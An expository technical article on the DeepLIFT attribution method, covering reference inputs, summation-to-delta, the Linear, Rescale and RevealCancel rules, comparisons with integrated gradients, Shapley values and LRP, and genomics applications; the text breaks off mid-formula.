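# DeepLIFT: contribution multipliers, the summation-to-delta property, and their failure on multiplicative gates in LSTMs

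## Explaining an output by its difference from a reference

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single output of a neural network. It compares the output for one input with the output for a reference input, which the user chooses as a neutral point of comparison, and divides the difference among the input features. Shrikumar, Greenside, Shcherbina and Kundaje (2016), all at Stanford University, first described the method in a preprint, *Not Just A Black Box*. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, revised the rules into what became the standard version. The 2017 paper omits the preprint's rule for multiplying two varying quantities, which affects networks with multiplicative gates, such as LSTMs.

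A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two older choices, the sigmoid and tanh, are S-shaped curves that flatten out at both ends. Although every step can be inspected, a list of a million weights does not explain why a network took a particular image for an 8. An attribution is an attempt to explain this by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a letter of DNA) a number for its contribution to the output. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define an attribution method as one that takes an input $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ and one output neuron of interest,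 and returns $N$ numbers for the contributions of each $x_i$ to that neuron.

If a model is a single weighted sum, each feature contributes its weight times its value to the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the gradient as the natural counterpart of those weights in a deep network. The gradient is the set of partial derivatives of the output, one per input feature, and each derivative gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Multiplying each derivative by the feature's value gives the attribution known as gradient × input. This method is fast because one backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The obvious alternative is to alter the features one by one and rerun the network after each change. For a DNA sequence of 2,000 letters, where each position could hold any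 of three other letters, that takes 6,000 runs.

### Two ways the gradient misleads

Shrikumar and her co-authors built the case for DeepLIFT on two very small networks. In the first, two inputs feed a ReLU neuron $h$, and the output $y$ is one minus $h$:

$$h = \max(0,\ 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h.$$

With both inputs at 0, $h$ is 1 and $y$ is 0. With both inputs at 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so $h$ is 0 and $y$ is 1. Only the two inputs can account for this rise in the output. But whenever $i_1 + i_2$ exceeds 1, as it does here, the ReLU is off and a small change in either input leaves $h$ at 0. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and gradient × input gives each input a score of zero. This is called saturation, which means that the inputs have already had their full effect and small changes in them no longer affect the output.

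Removing one input at a time does no better. If $i_1$ is reset to 0 while $i_2$ stays at 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 0, so $h$ is still 0 and $y$ is still 1. Either input alone is enough to produce the output, so removing just one of them doesn't change it.

The sigmoid and tanh also saturate, at both ends of their range. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues singled out the gates of long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and use gates to control what they keep in memory. A gate that is almost fully open or fully shut has a gradient close to zero, although its state may matter a great deal. Gates were therefore part of the argument for DeepLIFT from the beginning, but its method of assigning contributions later failed on them.

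The second small network is a single ReLU with a bias of −10, so that $y = \max(0, x - 10)$. Below $x = 10$, the output and the gradient are both zero. Just above it, at $x = 10 + \varepsilon$, the output is $\varepsilon$ and the gradient is 1. Gradient × input then assigns $10 + \varepsilon$ to $x$ and −10 to the bias. These scores sum to the output, but the score for $x$ has jumped from 0 to more than 10 while the output has barely changed, which is known as the thresholding problem.

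How often these problems occur in trained networks depends on the task. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient × input did about as well as a method free of both defects, and concluded that saturation and thresholding are probably uncommon there. They also trained a network on simulated DNA to detect motifs, short patterns to which two regulatory proteins bind, and compared the importance scores with how well each stretch of DNA matched a motif. On this task, however, the gradient × input scores rose sharply at a certain match strength and hardly distinguished between stronger matches, so some weak matches scored far too high.

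### The reference and the sum

In both examples the trouble comes from measuring the slope at one point, when what needs explaining is a change over some distance. DeepLIFT measures the change itself. The user chooses a reference input and runs the network on it, and the value that each neuron takes in this run is its reference activation. For a neuron $x$ that computes $f(i_1, i_2, \ldots)$, the reference activation is

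$$x^0 = f(i_1^0, i_2^0, \ldots),$$

where the superscript 0 marks values from the reference run. The user has only the input to choose, and one forward pass settles the rest. Each neuron then has a difference-from-reference, $\Delta x = x - x^0$, which may be large even where the gradient is zero.

DeepLIFT divides the difference-from-reference of a target neuron $t$ among the neurons that feed it. Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be a set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute $t$, and write $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$ for the contribution of $x_i$, the part of $\Delta t$ that the method assigns to it. The contributions must satisfy

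$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

This requirement is called summation-to-delta. Other authors call it completeness or, in game theory, efficiency. The contributions have the same total whether the set is the input features or a complete intermediate layer. DeepLIFT finds the contributions in a single backward pass, much like the one for gradients, but with a finite-difference quantity called the multiplier in place of each derivative.

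In the saturated network, with both inputs at 0 as the reference, the output differs from its reference value by 1, and DeepLIFT assigns half of that difference to each input. For the ReLU with a bias of −10 and a reference of $x = 0$, the contribution of $x$ is zero up to the threshold and $\varepsilon$ just beyond it, so it grows smoothly from zero. The bias gets no contribution because it is the same in both runs. In an example from the 2016 preprint, a ReLU that is active on the reference input is inactive on the actual input. The output drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and the gradients are again zero. DeepLIFT assigns a third of the drop to one input and two thirds to the other, so the two contributions add up to −0.4.

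### Choosing the reference

The contributions depend on the reference. Suppose the reference for the saturated network were $i_1 = 1$, $i_2 = 0$. The output there is already 1, so at $i_1 = i_2 = 1$ there is no difference to explain and the second input gets a contribution of zero. The network and the input are the same as before, so the attribution differs only because the reference changed. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users choose a reference by asking themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and answering from knowledge of the field.

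For MNIST, the 2017 paper used an image of all zeros, the plain background on which the digits stand. A pixel that is blank in the input image therefore has a difference of zero, and hence a contribution of zero, even if its blankness distinguishes a 3 from an 8. DNA has no such blank. A network usually receives each position as four numbers, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others, so four zeros correspond to no letter. For simulated DNA, the paper used the background frequencies of the letters at every position, 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. As an alternative, it shuffled each sequence several times, used each shuffled copy as a reference and averaged the results.

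Both kinds of reference are still in use. The DeepLIFT scores for *EssTFNet*, a recent model that predicts which human genes are essential, use background letter probabilities as the baseline. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, part of the documentation of a genomics software library, recommends shuffles that preserve how often each pair of neighboring letters occurs, since these break up the motifs but keep the sequence's general composition. It also shows that one shuffle is too few, because the attribution is zero by definition wherever the shuffled copy has the same letter as the original, and only averaging over many copies removes these accidental gaps. Which kind of reference is best is still an open question nearly a decade after the 2017 paper. The tutorial's author doubts that anyone knows the answer, partly because there is no clear way to evaluate references.

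### Three related methods

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, also starts from a reference, which they call a baseline. It moves the input along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient of the output $F$ along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each feature has traveled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

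These attributions always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In the saturated network, each derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each input gets one half, the same as under DeepLIFT. Computing them takes longer than DeepLIFT because approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, while DeepLIFT takes one backward pass.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players. Each player's share is their average marginal effect over all the orders in which the players can join. For a network, the players are the features, and a feature joins when it switches from its reference value to its actual one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among attributions that sum to the output's difference from its reference value, the Shapley value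 is the only one that meets two further conditions: a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall when a change to the model leaves that feature's effect the same or makes it larger. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of features that exact calculation is infeasible for an image or a long DNA sequence.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even though each method's attributions sum to the output's change from the baseline. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline inputs of zero and actual inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, considered the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

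Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an older method, introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It passes the output value backward, with no reference subtracted, so that every layer carries the same total. The basic rule divides each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to their weighted signals. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as DeepLIFT with every reference activation fixed at zero. The two methods differ in most real networks, because biases make many neurons active even when the input is all zeros. Bach and his co-authors also showed that a rule can conserve the total and still divide it poorly, a warning that applies to any method of this family. They constructed such a rule for a simple linear classifier. It gives every feature the same sign as the output, so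 no feature can count as evidence against the decision.

### Use in genomics

In the 2016 preprint that introduced DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues tested it on DNA. They trained a network to recognize 200-letter sequences that contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. Genomics has since become one of the main fields that use the method. *Position* (2026), a critique of how genomics researchers evaluate interpretability methods, lists DeepLIFT among the most common attribution methods in the field.

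A study from August 2026 illustrates how biologists want to use attribution. In *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from sequence alone which stretches of DNA are open to proteins in mouse embryonic stem cells. To find motifs too weak for conventional searches, they then scored every letter with DeepSHAP, a method based on DeepLIFT that averages over several references. One of these motifs, in a regulatory region of the gene *Btbd11*, had five mismatches to the textbook pattern. When the team used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change two of its letters in living cells, the DNA around it became significantly less accessible, though the change differed slightly from the prediction. This experiment tests the network and the attribution method together, so it doesn't show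 how much each contributed to the result. Scanning the same regions for matches to the textbook patterns produced many more candidates, but among those missing from the network-based map, even the 5,000 best matches showed almost no specific binding by the proteins in question.

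## Multipliers and the chain rule that links layers

Summation-to-delta fixes the total of the contributions but not the share of each input. If two pixels account for a difference of 1, half could go to each, or 3 to one and −2 to the other. DeepLIFT settles the shares one operation at a time. It has a rule for each kind of operation in a network, and it chains the results together to get from the output back to the input features. The quantity that it chains is the multiplier. For a neuron $x$ that contributes to a target $t$, Shrikumar and colleagues define it as

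$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x}.$$

If a neuron is 4 above its reference activation and contributes 2 to the target, its multiplier is 0.5. A partial derivative is also a change in output divided by a change in input, but for an infinitesimal change at a single point. The multiplier uses the full difference between the reference run and the actual run, so it can be well above zero where the derivative is zero, and close to zero where the derivative is 1.

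### Rules for single operations

Most of a network consists of weighted sums and one-input nonlinearities such as the ReLU. The Linear rule covers the weighted sums, in both fully connected and convolutional layers. Write the sum once for the actual input and once for the reference:

$$y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad y^0 = b + \sum_i w_i x_i^0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

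$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \,\Delta x_i.$$

The bias $b$ is the same in both runs, so it cancels. Each remaining term involves only one input, so it is natural to treat that term as the input's contribution. The multiplier is then the weight $w_i$.

Because the multipliers are the weights, they can differ between two networks that give the same output for every DNA sequence. The four numbers that encode a position always add up to 1, so adding 5 to all four weights and subtracting 5 from the bias doesn't change the output for any real sequence. But if the reference is all zeros, this change raises the contribution of the letter that is present by 5. In their 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended subtracting the mean of the four weights from each of them and adjusting the bias to compensate. An all-zero reference then gives each first-layer neuron its average value over the four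 letters. If the reference uses letter frequencies, the four differences at a position sum to zero, so adding a constant to the weights doesn't affect the position's total.

The Rescale rule covers a nonlinearity $y = f(x)$. Here there is only one input, so summation-to-delta leaves no choice. The whole of $\Delta y$ must go to $x$, and the multiplier is

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} = \frac{f(x) - f(x^0)}{x - x^0}.$$

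This is the slope of the straight line that joins two points on the curve of $f$, one from each run. For a ReLU it always lies between 0 and 1. For the ReLU with a bias of −10 and a reference of $x = 0$, the output at $x = 20$ is 10, so the multiplier is 0.5, while the derivative is 1. Just past the threshold, at $x = 10 + \varepsilon$, the derivative is still 1 but the multiplier is only $\varepsilon/(10 + \varepsilon)$.

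When $x$ equals its reference value $x^0$, the ratio is 0/0. The ratio approaches the derivative of $f$ at $x^0$ as $x$ approaches $x^0$, so DeepLIFT uses the derivative there. It also uses the derivative when the difference between $x$ and $x^0$ is tiny, because dividing one tiny number by another magnifies rounding errors. Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, switches to the derivative when the difference is smaller than $10^{-10}$, a threshold that users can change.

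A neuron's multiplier matters even when its difference is zero. The neuron's own contribution is then zero, but the multiplier still affects the contributions assigned to the neurons that feed into it. Suppose $x = i_1 - i_2$ and both inputs have risen by 1, so $x$ has not changed. If the multiplier of $x$ is 1, $i_1$ gets a contribution of 1 and $i_2$ gets −1. If it is 0, both get 0. The contributions sum to zero either way, but only the first pair shows that two effects have canceled. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), which extends the Rescale rule to chains of separate models, sets the ratio to zero where one model's output has not changed.

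The 2017 paper also allows separate multipliers for the positive and negative parts of a difference. Under the Linear and Rescale rules the two are equal, so each neuron needs only one multiplier.

### Chaining the multipliers

Suppose inputs $x_i$ feed a layer of neurons $y_j$, which in turn feed a target $z$. The rules above give the multipliers from each $x_i$ to each $y_j$, and from each $y_j$ to $z$. The chain rule for multipliers combines them:

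$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}.$$

DeepLIFT finds the multiplier from $x_i$ to $z$ by multiplying the multipliers along each route between them and adding the products. This rule has the same form as the chain rule of calculus, so DeepLIFT can work backward from the output through any number of layers, as backpropagation does for gradients.

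In the saturated network from the background section, for example, the hidden neuron is $h = \max(0, u)$, where $u = 1 - i_1 - i_2$, and the output is $y = 1 - h$. Both inputs are 0 in the reference run and 1 in the actual run.

The backward pass starts at the output. Since $y = 1 - h$, the Linear rule gives $h$ a multiplier of −1. The ReLU's input $u$ has fallen by 2, from 1 to −1, and its output has fallen by 1, from 1 to 0, so the Rescale rule gives it a multiplier of $-1/-2 = 0.5$. Each input enters $u$ with a weight of −1, so the multiplier from each input to $y$ is $(-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$. Each input has risen by 1, so each contributes 0.5.

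| Quantity | Reference | Actual | Difference | Multiplier to $y$ | Contribution to $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $i_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $i_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $u$ | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| $h$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The output has risen by 1, and the contributions sum to 1 at every stage, whether measured at the two inputs, at $u$ or at $h$. The ordinary gradient is also a product of factors along this path, but the derivative of the ReLU at $u = -1$ is 0, so the whole product is 0.

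If the second input were 3 instead of 1, $u$ would fall to −3 and the ReLU's multiplier would be 0.25, so the contributions would be 0.25 and 0.75. The Rescale rule thus divides the effect of a nonlinearity among the inputs in proportion to what each added to the weighted sum.

### When the total comes out right

The chain rule preserves summation-to-delta, and the proof takes one line. Multiply each input's multiplier by its difference, add up the results and change the order of summation:

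$$\sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z} \Big( \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\,\Delta x_i \Big) = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z.$$

The middle step replaces the bracket with $\Delta y_j$, which is valid only if the contributions to each $y_j$ from its own inputs sum to $\Delta y_j$. The last step likewise requires the contributions of the $y_j$ to $z$ to sum to $\Delta z$. For a deeper network, the same argument applies layer by layer.

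The proof therefore rests on two conditions. First, for every operation, each input's difference times its multiplier, summed over all inputs, must equal the change in the output. Second, where a neuron feeds several others, the sum must include each of these connections exactly once. If both hold, the total is correct for a network of any depth and with any kinds of operation.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* proves the same result for chains of models that need not be neural networks. In one example, a simulated lender's model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies' models. The lender computes how much each score contributed to its decision and sends that figure to the company that produced the score, which divides it among its own model's features. No company has to reveal its model, but all must use consistent reference inputs. The fraud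 model and the lender's model are sets of decision trees, and the credit model is a neural network. Mixing model types does not affect the total, because the attribution method used on each model is complete.

An operation that is not complete causes an error that can be calculated. Let $r_j$ be the part of $\Delta y_j$ that the contributions of its inputs leave out:

$$r_j = \Delta y_j - \sum_i m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}\,\Delta x_i.$$

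Substituting this into the proof gives

$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \Delta z - \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, r_j.$$

The final total includes each local error multiplied by the multiplier between that operation and the output. An error has no effect if that multiplier is zero, and two errors can cancel, so a correct total doesn't prove that every operation was complete.

Max-pooling, which image networks use to keep only the largest of several neighboring values, can produce a local error. Suppose the two inputs to a maximum are 2 and 0 in the reference run and 1 and 3 in the actual run. The output rises from 2 to 3. If software uses the ordinary derivative as the multiplier, the first input has a multiplier of 0 and the second, now the larger, has a multiplier of 1. Their contributions are then 0 and 3, although the output rose by only 1. The error disappears if all the inputs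 have the same reference value, because the change in the output then equals the change in the input that is largest in the actual run. Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the documentation of the original software, mentions this problem but reports that it has not been salient in practice.

In this case, the 2016 preprint assigned the whole change in the output to the input that is largest in the actual run. That rule fails if this input has not changed. For example, when the inputs go from 3 and 2 to 1 and 2, the output falls by 1, but the second input, now the largest, has a difference of zero, so no multiplier can give it a contribution of −1. Captum avoids the problem by assigning a rise to the input that is largest in the actual run and a fall to the input that was largest in the reference run. In both cases the chosen input must have changed, so the multiplier always exists.

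The condition on connections is easier to meet. If $x$ feeds $y_1 = 2x$ and $y_2 = 3x$, and $z$ is their sum, then the multiplier from $x$ to $z$ is $2 + 3 = 5$. Ordinary gradient software already sums over such connections correctly. An implementation can still go wrong when it stores activations, because DeepLIFT needs a separate pair for each use of a nonlinearity. Captum stores only one pair for each activation module, and it can stop with an error if a network uses the same module twice.

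### Backpropagation with average slopes

The Linear rule uses the same number as the gradient, namely the weight, and the two chain rules have the same form. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore differs from gradient calculation only at the nonlinearities. Ancona and colleagues turned this observation into a formal result. They wrote a generalized derivative of an output $x_c$ with respect to an input $x_i$ as a sum over all the paths $p$ that connect them:

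$$\frac{\partial^g x_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g(z)_p \Big).$$

Along each path, this formula multiplies all the weights $w$ together with one factor $g(z)$ for each nonlinearity, where $z$ is that nonlinearity's input. If $g$ is the ordinary derivative $f'$, the result is the gradient. Their Proposition 2 states that the DeepLIFT contribution of $x_i$ is $\Delta x_i$ times this generalized derivative, with

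$$g(z) = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}.$$

This is the Rescale multiplier, which equals the average of $f'$ between $z^0$ and $z$. DeepLIFT therefore amounts to backpropagation with each derivative replaced by an average slope.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fits the same formula. In the version that Ancona and colleagues studied, $g$ is $f(z)/z$, the output of the nonlinearity divided by its input. Because the sigmoid equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, this ratio is already about 50 at $z = 0.01$ and grows without limit as $z$ approaches 0. The sigmoid's DeepLIFT multiplier can never exceed 0.25, the sigmoid's steepest slope. In their experiments, this version of LRP failed on networks with sigmoids.

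The proposition also makes DeepLIFT easy to program. Software can override the gradient of each nonlinearity in an existing network instead of rebuilding the network from special layers. Captum runs the actual and reference inputs through the network together, then replaces the gradient at each activation function with the ratio of the output difference to the input difference. According to Kundaje Lab, such programs give the same results as the original software with the Rescale rule if the network contains only linear layers, convolutions and one-input nonlinearities.

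Ancona and colleagues similarly restrict their formula to pooling and to fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers "without multiplicative units". Each factor along a path in the formula is either a fixed weight or the slope of a function of one variable. An LSTM's gates multiply two varying signals, which fits neither case.

### One function, two sets of contributions

The chain rule for multipliers is a definition, which the 2017 paper introduces as consistent with summation-to-delta. Nothing outside the network's layers determines what the multiplier between two distant neurons should be. In calculus, the chain rule is a theorem because the derivative of a composite function already has its own definition, and the theorem states that multiplying the derivatives of its parts gives the same answer.

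Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. In a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, each hidden neuron's weighted sum changes at a constant rate along this line, so the average slope of its activation function equals the Rescale multiplier, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree exactly. With a second layer of nonlinearities, the gradient at each point is a product of slopes. Integrated gradients averages these products, while DeepLIFT multiplies separate averages, so the results generally differ.

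As a result, DeepLIFT can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated this with a pair of small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ differ only in whether they subtract 1 before or after the first ReLU. The order changes the intermediate value only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both outputs are zero, so $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input. For example, when the inputs change from a reference of $x_1 = x_2 = 0$ to $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output of each network rises from 0 to 1.

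In $f$, the inner ReLUs pass on both inputs unchanged, with multipliers of 1. The input of the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 0.5. The contributions are $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$ for $x_1$ and $-0.5 \times 1 = -0.5$ for $x_2$.

In $g$, the input to the inner ReLU for $x_1$ goes from −1 to 2 and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The contributions are now 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

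Both pairs add up to 1, as summation-to-delta requires. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. The discrepancy in $g$ comes from the outer ReLU, whose input first drops below zero and becomes positive only halfway along the straight line from the reference to the input. The two ReLUs on the route from $x_1$ are therefore active together for only half of the line, which gives $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. DeepLIFT considers only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and treats the outer ReLU as active throughout.

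Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions. They argue that an attribution divides credit for the output among the inputs, and that implementation details should not affect this division. Training can also reach different weights for the same function depending on where it starts, and the explanation should not change as a result. They trace the failure to the chain rule, which does not hold in general for finite differences. The inequality they print to show this has only one intermediate quantity, so the intermediate difference cancels and the two sides are equal. The problem needs at least two inputs, because summation-to-delta assigns a single input the entire change in output regardless of the network's internal structure.

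In this example, each step in $g$ divides its change exactly as the Shapley value would, but the chained result differs from the true Shapley value by half a unit for each input. Lundberg and Lee explain that DeepLIFT's way of combining steps amounts to treating the nonlinear parts of the network as linear. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) similarly describes DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of Shapley values for a fixed reference. More computing time would not remove this bias, whereas a method that samples orders of the features gets closer to the true value as it takes more samples.

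DeepLIFT's creators accept the objection but defend the method for its speed. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) acknowledge that it may give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks" and may not always be the better choice. It is faster because it needs no numerical integral. In their test on a network for handwritten digits, DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds and a version of integrated gradients took 564 seconds with 10 steps, though they note that better batching would speed up integrated gradients. The time saved matters most when users average over many references, since each one requires a separate calculation.

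Ancona and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and integrated gradients by removing random sets of features from images and texts and checking how well the attributions predicted the change in the output. The two methods performed very similarly on most networks, especially simple ones, but not on an LSTM that classified movie reviews. In a 2018 test, Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods on hidden neurons instead. They reset the 10 percent of neurons that had moved furthest from their reference activations and compared the resulting change in the output with the sum of those neurons' contributions. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and integrated gradients had average errors within 1 percent of each other in both layers tested. But multiplying the gradient by the difference-from-reference did about as well, so this test provides little evidence of how closely DeepLIFT approximates integrated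 gradients on harder networks.

Whether the lack of invariance is acceptable depends on what the attributions are for. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* recommends its DeepLIFT-based method for debugging models and for finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests choosing a method with stronger guarantees and running it to completion, or using a directly interpretable model.

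### Choosing which output to explain

A classification network usually ends by turning unbounded scores, called logits, into probabilities, using a sigmoid for a yes-or-no question or a softmax for several classes. DeepLIFT could explain either the logit or the probability, and Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit.

The DeepLIFT paper suggests computing contributions to the logit instead of the probability because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so strong pieces of evidence have to share a limited total. Suppose a logit is $x_1 + x_2$, both inputs are 0 in the reference run, and a sigmoid follows. The reference probability is 0.5. If $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole difference of about 0.5. If both inputs are 100, the probability is still almost 1, and each input gets about 0.25. The contribution of $x_1$ to the probability has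 halved although $x_1$ is the same, while its contribution to the logit is 100 in both cases.

For a sigmoid, this choice matters only when comparing different inputs to the network. Switching from logit to probability multiplies all the contributions for one input by the same number, the sigmoid's multiplier, so their ranking and relative sizes stay the same. The logit is therefore the better choice for comparing a motif's importance across thousands of DNA sequences. For explaining a single prediction to a person, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* favors the probability because its scale is easier to understand.

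A softmax needs one further step, because its probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. A feature that adds 3 to the logit of every class changes none of the probabilities, yet it would get a contribution of 3 to each logit. The 2017 paper corrects this by subtracting the feature's average contribution over all $n$ classes:

$$C_i' = C_i - \frac{C_1 + C_2 + \cdots + C_n}{n}.$$

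Here $C_i$ is the feature's contribution to the logit of class $i$, and $C_i'$ is the corrected value. A feature that contributes 3 to every class now has a corrected value of zero for each, and one that contributes 4, 1 and 1 to three classes has corrected values of 2, −1 and −1. For each class, the corrected contributions add up exactly to the change in the gap between that class's logit and the average logit, rather than the change in the logit itself.

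## Separating positive and negative contributions

Under the Rescale rule, every input to a weighted sum shares the single multiplier of the nonlinearity that follows. That multiplier depends only on the net change in the sum. If one input pushes the sum up while another pushes it down, the attribution can therefore overlook an input that mattered. In their 2017 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

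$$h_1 = i_1 - i_2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0, h_1), \qquad o = i_1 - h_2 = \min(i_1, i_2).$$

If $i_1$ is larger, the ReLU outputs $i_1 - i_2$, and subtracting this from $i_1$ leaves $i_2$. If $i_2$ is larger, the ReLU outputs zero and the final output is $i_1$.

Suppose that both inputs are 0 in the reference run, and that $i_1 = 5$ and $i_2 = 3$ in the actual run. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 1, and the contributions to $h_2$ are 5 from $i_1$ and −3 from $i_2$. The first input also feeds the output directly, which adds 5, but the path through the ReLU subtracts 5. The final contributions are therefore 0 for $i_1$ and 3 for $i_2$. They add up to the output, but the output would have been 0 if $i_1$ had stayed at 0. If the two input values are swapped, the ReLU's output stays at 0, so its multiplier is 0 and $i_1$ receives the entire contribution.

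Gradient × input and integrated gradients have the same weakness. The same input is smaller along the whole straight line from the reference, so the derivative with respect to the larger input is always zero. The Shapley value would give each input 1.5.

### Sorting changes by sign

DeepLIFT's remedy is to keep the upward and downward changes apart. It splits each neuron's difference-from-reference into a positive and a negative part, and the neuron's contribution to a target $t$ splits in the same way:

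$$\Delta x = \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-, \qquad C_{\Delta x \Delta t} = C_{\Delta x^+ \Delta t} + C_{\Delta x^- \Delta t}.$$

For an input feature, one of the two parts is zero. For example, a pixel that is 0.8 brighter than its reference has a positive part of 0.8 and no negative part. A hidden neuron can have both, as in the example above, where $h_1$ has a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −3, giving a net difference of 2.

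The Linear rule produces these parts. For a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, it sorts the terms by whether they raise or lower the sum:

$$\Delta y^+ = \sum_{i:\, w_i \Delta x_i > 0} w_i \Delta x_i, \qquad \Delta y^- = \sum_{i:\, w_i \Delta x_i < 0} w_i \Delta x_i.$$

An input that is above its reference value but has a negative weight therefore counts toward $\Delta y^-$. Each input's multiplier is $w_i$ for the part of $\Delta y$ it contributes to and 0 for the other part.

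The rule sorts each input by the sign of its net effect on $y$, so the input's positive and negative parts both go into the same term. Suppose $x$ has a positive part of 5 and a negative part of −3, and its weight is 2. Its net effect on $y$ is 4, so the rule adds both 10 from the positive part and −6 from the negative part to $\Delta y^+$. The −6 doesn't enter $\Delta y^-$, even though it lowers the sum. When positive and negative changes partly cancel inside one neuron, the negative change is therefore no longer separate in the next layer.

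If the positive and negative parts of $\Delta x$ cancel exactly, the net change is zero, so its sign can't determine whether the contribution belongs to $\Delta y^+$ or $\Delta y^-$. The 2017 paper then sets the multiplier to $0.5\,w_i$ for both, so that the features behind $x$ can still receive contributions. With parts of 4 and −4 and a weight of 2, the positive part adds 4 to both $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$, and the negative part subtracts 4 from both, leaving the totals unchanged. If $\Delta y^+$ and $\Delta y^-$ have multipliers $m^+$ and $m^-$ to the target, the chained multiplier of $x$ is $w_i (m^+ + m^-)/2$.

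Splitting the differences does not by itself change any attribution, because the Rescale rule gives both parts the same multiplier.

### The RevealCancel rule

RevealCancel gives the two parts separate multipliers. For a nonlinearity $y = f(x)$ with reference activation $x^0$, it defines

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

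$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+ + \Delta x^-) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^+)\big],$$

and the multipliers are

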